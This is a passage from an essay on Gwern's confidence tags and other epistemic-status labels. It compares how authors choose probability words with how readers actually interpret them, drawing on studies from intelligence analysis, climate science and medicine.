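Gwern also uses "possible" in its ordinary sense. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a long essay about OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, describes much larger models as "both possible and useful". Here "possible" means feasible, and a reader who applied the tag's meaning would mistake a confident claim for one with about even odds. *Manual of Style* now recommends the Kesselman words for probabilities in the text as well as in the tags, so both senses can easily appear on the same page.

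### One tag for many claims

Gwern defines the confidence tag as how well supported an essay is, or how likely its ideas are to be right. The first is close to analytic confidence, and the second is likelihood. The tag's name suggests analytic confidence, but its eight grades express likelihood.

The two can differ, especially in the middle of the scale. Someone who had read only the *Wired* report in 2008 might have given dual n-back a 50 percent chance of raising IQ, and so might someone who had followed years of conflicting studies. Both would choose "possible", but one more good study should change the first person's estimate a lot and the second's hardly at all. Knowing how easily a confidence tag might change would be useful for pages that Gwern expects to keep revising for decades. The status tag can't show this because it describes the writing rather than the evidence, and a finished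 essay can rest on one weak study.

A single confidence tag is also hard to apply to a long essay, because the essay's claims can differ in certainty. The opening summary of *The Scaling Hypothesis* alone makes about ten claims. Some were established facts in 2020, such as that GPT-3 was the largest neural network anyone had trained. Others extrapolate from results, such as that researchers could make such models much larger. Gwern qualifies one explanation with "perhaps", that big networks work like many small ones averaged together. The central idea, that intelligence is little more than simple units and learning algorithms at a large enough scale, is far more ambitious than any of these.

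Suppose that an author writes an essay with ten claims and thinks three of them are 99 percent likely to be true, four 80 percent, two 60 percent and one 30 percent. The main thesis is one of the two at 60. There are at least three ways to choose a tag:

- **The thesis alone:** 60 percent, or "likely".
- **The average claim:** (3 × 99 + 4 × 80 + 2 × 60 + 30) ÷ 10, or about 77 percent, which is "highly likely".
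- **All ten together:** 0.99³ × 0.8⁴ × 0.6² × 0.3, or about 4 percent, which is "remote".

The last figure assumes the claims are independent. In a real essay they tend to be true or false together, which raises the figure, but the chance that all ten are true can't be higher than 30 percent, the chance that the weakest is true. That would still be "highly unlikely". An author who required every claim in an essay to be true would have to give low grades to nearly every long essay.

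Gwern evidently doesn't require this. The definition refers to an essay's "overall ideas", and *Manual of Style* calls for confidence in the contents "broadly, overall". That rules out the third method but leaves the first two, which give different tags here. Grading the thesis seems better, because an author could raise an average by adding safe background facts without strengthening the argument.

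Even a well-chosen tag for the thesis doesn't cover the other nine claims, so readers have to judge those more by the wording of individual sentences. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern thought it "unlikely" that many organizations would change their approach to research because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. AI companies did go on to compete at building ever larger models, which supported the essay's thesis but went against this forecast. On Kesselman's list, though, "unlikely" means a 31 to 45 percent chance, so if Gwern meant the word in her sense, the forecast was only slightly wrong.

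## Epistemic-status labels and how readers understand them

An epistemic status is a note, usually at the top of a post, in which the author tells readers how much to believe it or how it was written. Writers on LessWrong and related blogs often use these notes, but few choose from a fixed list as Gwern does. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, the blogger Devon Zuegel (2018) claimed "high confidence" about her own experience and "mid-high confidence" that it applied to other people. She rated her effort as low to medium because she had dictated a draft off the top of her head and read it over once.

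Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, suggested that LessWrong give these notes a standard field. A commenter called Pattern replied with a list of what authors were already putting in them. Some authors stated their belief in the idea, while others described their knowledge of the subject or the state of the science behind it. The list also included legal disclaimers ("I am not a nutritionist") and warnings about politics or difficult mathematics.

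Gwern's confidence tag covers only how strongly the writer believes the idea. The most serious omission seems to be the writer's expertise. A pharmacologist and a hobbyist can both call a claim about a drug "likely", and most readers would want to know which of them is writing.

### From muflax to free text

In the same discussion, a commenter called quanticle traced the practice from muflax to Gwern and then to Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander turned Gwern's tags into free text, which other writers took as permission to be witty. Quanticle thought Alexander used the text mainly as a disclaimer on wildly speculative posts.

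Gwern confirms that he took the idea from muflax, but the claim that Alexander took it from Gwern rests on quanticle's word. In *Status*, Rice mentions Slate Star Codex's disclaimers and Gwern's tags as related ideas but doesn't say that one came from the other. Another commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, found the notes off-putting partly because using them felt like copying Alexander, which suggests that Alexander made them popular but doesn't show where he found them. The name is a small reason to doubt that he took the idea from Gwern, because "epistemic status" is closer to muflax's "epistemic state" than to Gwern's "belief" or "confidence", though Alexander may have known both versions.

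quanticle also said that the original purpose was to give everyone a standard set of words, so that people could compare how confident they were and reach agreement faster. That fits Gwern's version better than muflax's, since one person can disown old texts in any words at all.

Issa Rice copied Gwern's scheme more or less directly. The belief tags described in *Belief* have the same eight grades, but pages with nothing to believe or disbelieve have no tag, where Gwern would use "log". Rice, who likes to think of every page as a draft, has no status tag beyond "mostly finished". Rice found the belief tags most useful on interesting pages that had taken little work. Publishing such pages still carried some risk, since readers might decide that someone was a heretic for posting an idea, even one tagged "unlikely".

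Rice saw a trade-off between standard labels and precise ones. The site included school assignments, transcripts and ideas that came in the shower, and readers couldn't learn much about the origin of each from a few fixed words.

### A fixed list or a text box

Raemon's field would have had three options: "exploratory", "my best guess" and "authoritative". A finer scale might have left authors unable to choose. Authors could also have added comments or left the field empty. Raemon, who was helping to develop the site, hoped a default would help newcomers, and even regular readers who found the existing notes hard to interpret.

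quanticle wanted the fixed options and would have limited the comments to about 140 characters. With a fixed list, readers can compare posts and software can filter them. Free text had produced statuses such as "Casual", and quanticle mostly ignored them. When Vladimir Nesov objected that a fixed list would feel like a multiple-choice test in which every answer is slightly wrong, quanticle replied that "losing nuance is a cost to the writer, but a benefit to the reader."

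Adam Zerner thought that the tone of a free-text note was informative too. He took "casual" to mean that the author had done little research and was only moderately confident, since a more confident author would probably have said so. Said Achmiz answered that such inferences depend on shared culture, which he often lacked despite having read the site's writers since before LessWrong existed. Achmiz's argument is stronger because a specialist can also write casually about something she is sure of, and I think most outsiders would agree.

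Neither side pointed out that the three options describe different things. "Exploratory" describes a kind of writing, "my best guess" a belief, and "authoritative" the author's standing. A best guess can have a 30 or a 95 percent chance of being right, so two posts with that label needn't be comparable in the way quanticle wanted. A commenter called ESRogs asked whether Raemon had tried the labels on existing posts, and Raemon had not. Raemon wanted a separate feature for explicit probabilities, where authors would attach them to individual claims and readers could add their own. That would also have avoided Gwern's difficulty of choosing one tag for an essay with many claims.

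Worley would have done without epistemic-status labels altogether, arguing that a better writer expresses the right degree of confidence in the text. Raemon gave the example of Sarah Constantin, a blogger who had written a post more confidently than she felt. When readers complained, she said that trying to sound modest enough for them made it harder to think. Worley, by contrast, found that imagining how readers would take a sentence helped in working out what to believe. Both accounts are plausible, and a label suits writers like Constantin, but anyone who quotes a confident paragraph will probably omit the label.

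Zuegel argued that labels let people publish work they are uncertain about. She had written an essay arguing that totalitarian government might make sense in a very small state such as Singapore. The essay was well researched, but she could argue the opposite just as well, so she left it in a folder for years. Later she happily explained the idea to a friend, because in conversation she could add that she wasn't sure of it. She realized that she could do the same in a post by putting a note at the top.

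An epistemic-status note can serve its purpose only if readers understand it roughly as the author does. Rice thought Gwern's eight grades were "self-explanatory", and researchers have been testing that kind of assumption since Kent's time.

### What readers take the words to mean

Wark sent a questionnaire with 41 expressions to intelligence agencies and policy staffs, and 240 analysts and 63 policy officers replied. For each expression, respondents chose a probability in steps of ten percentage points or marked it "Not Applicable". Wark counted a meaning as agreed if at least 70 percent of the answers were within 10 points of the most common one and fewer than 20 percent of respondents had marked the expression "Not Applicable".

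Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. "Likely" passed, with 83 percent of analysts answering within 10 points of 70. "Unlikely" passed at 20. "Highly likely" also passed, although analysts most often put it at 90 and policy officers at 80. "Serious possibility", the phrase from the Yugoslavia estimate, failed. "Possibly" also failed. The most common answer for it was 50, but only about half of each group answered within 10 points of that.

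Gwern's use of "possible" for the middle of the scale therefore matches the most common answer, but it would still mislead many people. The match may also be partly due to Wark's method. If someone marked a range, Wark recorded its average, so a respondent who shared Kent's view that "possible" covers everything from 10 to 90 would have counted as a 50. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of language models that also reviews research on people, describes a synthesis of 20 earlier studies. The synthesis found broad agreement on most of 52 expressions, with "possible" as the notable exception.

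NATO intelligence analysts later ran a smaller experiment with 23 officers, from squadron leaders to a lieutenant general. The officers read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", in which only the estimative words changed, and gave a probability for each. They mostly agreed on "better than even", but their answers differed widely for many other phrases. The officers knew Kent's scale but evidently weren't using it, which shows that knowing a scale is not enough to make someone apply it. Twenty-three people are too few to give reliable averages.

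More recent work with professionals found similar results. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) showed 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart linking people to an insurgent group. In one version, each link was labeled with an estimative word, and participants judged how likely that person was to be a member. Their answers varied widely and didn't fully match the official lists. English was not their first language, which may have contributed to both problems, but the same is true of many LessWrong readers.

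The largest public dataset comes from an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in which more than 5,000 people made over 150,000 judgments. *CAPphrase* (2026) reports that each person compared ten pairs of phrases and then gave a percentage for each of 19. Kucharski's summary of the results, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports that answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which British officials define as 40 to 50 percent. The phrase also breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possible".

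People agreed about the order of phrases that were far apart, and nobody ranked "almost no chance" above "will happen". They disagreed about phrases in the middle, splitting almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable. More than half of the percentages they gave were multiples of 10 and almost another third ended in 5, so the line Kesselman draws between 55 and 56 percent is much finer than most people's sense of the words. The participants had chosen to take a quiz about probability, and the general public might well vary more.

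### Numbers beside the words

An organization can try to standardize what probability words mean by publishing a table, as ODNI does in Directive 203. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this works with 924 people, about half of them Australian. They read eight sentences from US intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the words, a second could click a link to the official table, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the word, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence. Everyone gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's writers meant.

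The researchers then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one:

overlap = width shared by both ranges ÷ total width covered by the two

Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent, when the official range is 5 to 20 percent, scored about 53 percent, because the two ranges overlap by 10 points and together span 19. Ranges that didn't overlap scored below zero.

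| What people saw | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap figures understate how well people understood the words, because the measure penalizes narrow ranges. Someone who answers 60 to 70 percent for "likely" is entirely within the official range of 55 to 80 percent but scores only 40 percent. The best estimates are a fairer guide. About four in ten were wrong when people saw only the words, and fewer than two in ten were wrong when the numbers were included in brackets.

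The link made little difference partly because fewer than half of the people who had it clicked on it, and those who did looked up an average of two of the eight sentences. Even the people who clicked reached an overlap of only 44 percent. Finding the range for one of Gwern's tags takes more effort than clicking a link.

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015), people in Britain and Australia read sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, and estimated the probabilities they expressed. Although the readers had access to the IPCC's table defining its probability words, only 25 to 27 percent of their best estimates were within its ranges. When Ho and colleagues replaced the official ranges with ones based on how Americans used the words,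 the figure rose to between 40 and 50 percent. A list that follows ordinary usage therefore needs less explaining, but half or more of the estimates still fell outside its ranges.

Readers also misinterpret officially defined probability terms in medicine. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reviews studies of the standard terms in European drug leaflets. In one study of 120 patients taking statins, those who read that a side effect was "common" estimated the chance at 34 percent on average, compared with 8 percent for those who saw the equivalent number.

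 For "rare", the same review gives 18 percent against 2.

People may also act differently when they see a number instead of a word. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that could win £2. They told some that a win was "likely" and others that the chance was 75 percent. Each person then named the lowest price they would accept for the ticket. People took "likely" to mean anything from 25 to 100 percent, with an average of 69. But those who read it as roughly 75 percent still asked about 23 pence less than people who had seen the number. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to a dislike of ambiguity, because a person who guesses the meaning correctly still can't be sure of it. Only 61 people had read the word that way and the margin of error was wide, so the real difference could be much smaller.

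### A tag without its range

A tag such as "likely" on gwern.net has no number beside it, so most readers will supply their own number. The table compares Kesselman's ranges with what people said the words meant. The figures for Wark are the analysts' most common answers, and those for the two recent experiments are averages.

| Word | Kesselman | Wark | Wintle and colleagues | Bodenberger and Thommes |
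|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 56–70% | 70% | 75% | 69% |
| Unlikely | 31–45% | 20% | 22% | 27% |

The figures for "likely" fit Kesselman's range reasonably well, at or just above its top. All three figures for "unlikely" are below her range for that word and inside her range for "highly unlikely". If Gwern gives an idea a 40 percent chance and follows Kesselman in tagging it "unlikely", a typical reader will think that Gwern gives it about one chance in four. Writing "unlikely (31–45%)" would prevent most of this misunderstanding and add only a few characters.

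These experiments tested how people interpret probability words applied to events such as heat waves and winning tickets, not to essays. An essay, unlike an event, can be partly right, so a reader might take "likely" to mean that most of its claims are true. Regular readers may also learn how a particular author uses the words, but a tag at the top of a page gives them less context than a sentence in an intelligence report does. The experiments are good evidence that the words alone don't convey Kesselman's percentages, but much weaker evidence about how readers interpret the tags.

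### Overlapping ranges and separate bands

Egg Syntax proposed in the August 2024 LessWrong post *AIS terminology proposal* that AI safety researchers adopt a standard scale, especially when writing about risk for the public. The post recommended the IPCC's terms because climate scientists had used and refined them for about thirty years in a publicly controversial field.

| IPCC term | Range | IPCC term | Range |
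|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| More likely than not | over 50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |

Most of the IPCC's ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", whereas Kesselman's bands are separate. Egg Syntax learned of her list only when a commenter brought up Gwern's tags, and still preferred the IPCC's scale. Egg Syntax argued that researchers seldom want to claim that something is 56 to 70 percent likely, and can more often say that it is at least 66 percent likely. If they did have a narrow range in mind, they could give a number.

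This is a good argument for statements about risk. Scientists often have enough evidence to rule out low probabilities but not to say how high the true one is. A city deciding whether to build a sea wall may need to know only that flooding is at least 66 percent likely. Forcing the scientists to choose between "likely" and "highly likely" would make them claim more knowledge than they have.

The IPCC's ranges overlap, but people don't naturally hear the words that way. If a writer who could have chosen "very likely" says "likely", a reader will reasonably infer that the chance is below 90 percent. Wintle and colleagues suspected that this confusion helped explain why people followed the IPCC's scale less closely than the US one.

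Separate bands are better for checking an author's record. If 90 percent of the claims an author calls "likely" turn out to be true, the author has been underconfident by Kesselman's list and should use stronger words. On the IPCC's scale, 90 percent is within the range for "likely", so the record gives no reason to change.

Bands also suit labels used mainly for comparison. One commenter on the proposal valued Gwern's tags for giving "a relative sense" of how far to trust a piece of evidence. To compare pages this way, readers need each page to have exactly one grade, and they need to know the order of the grades more than their percentages.
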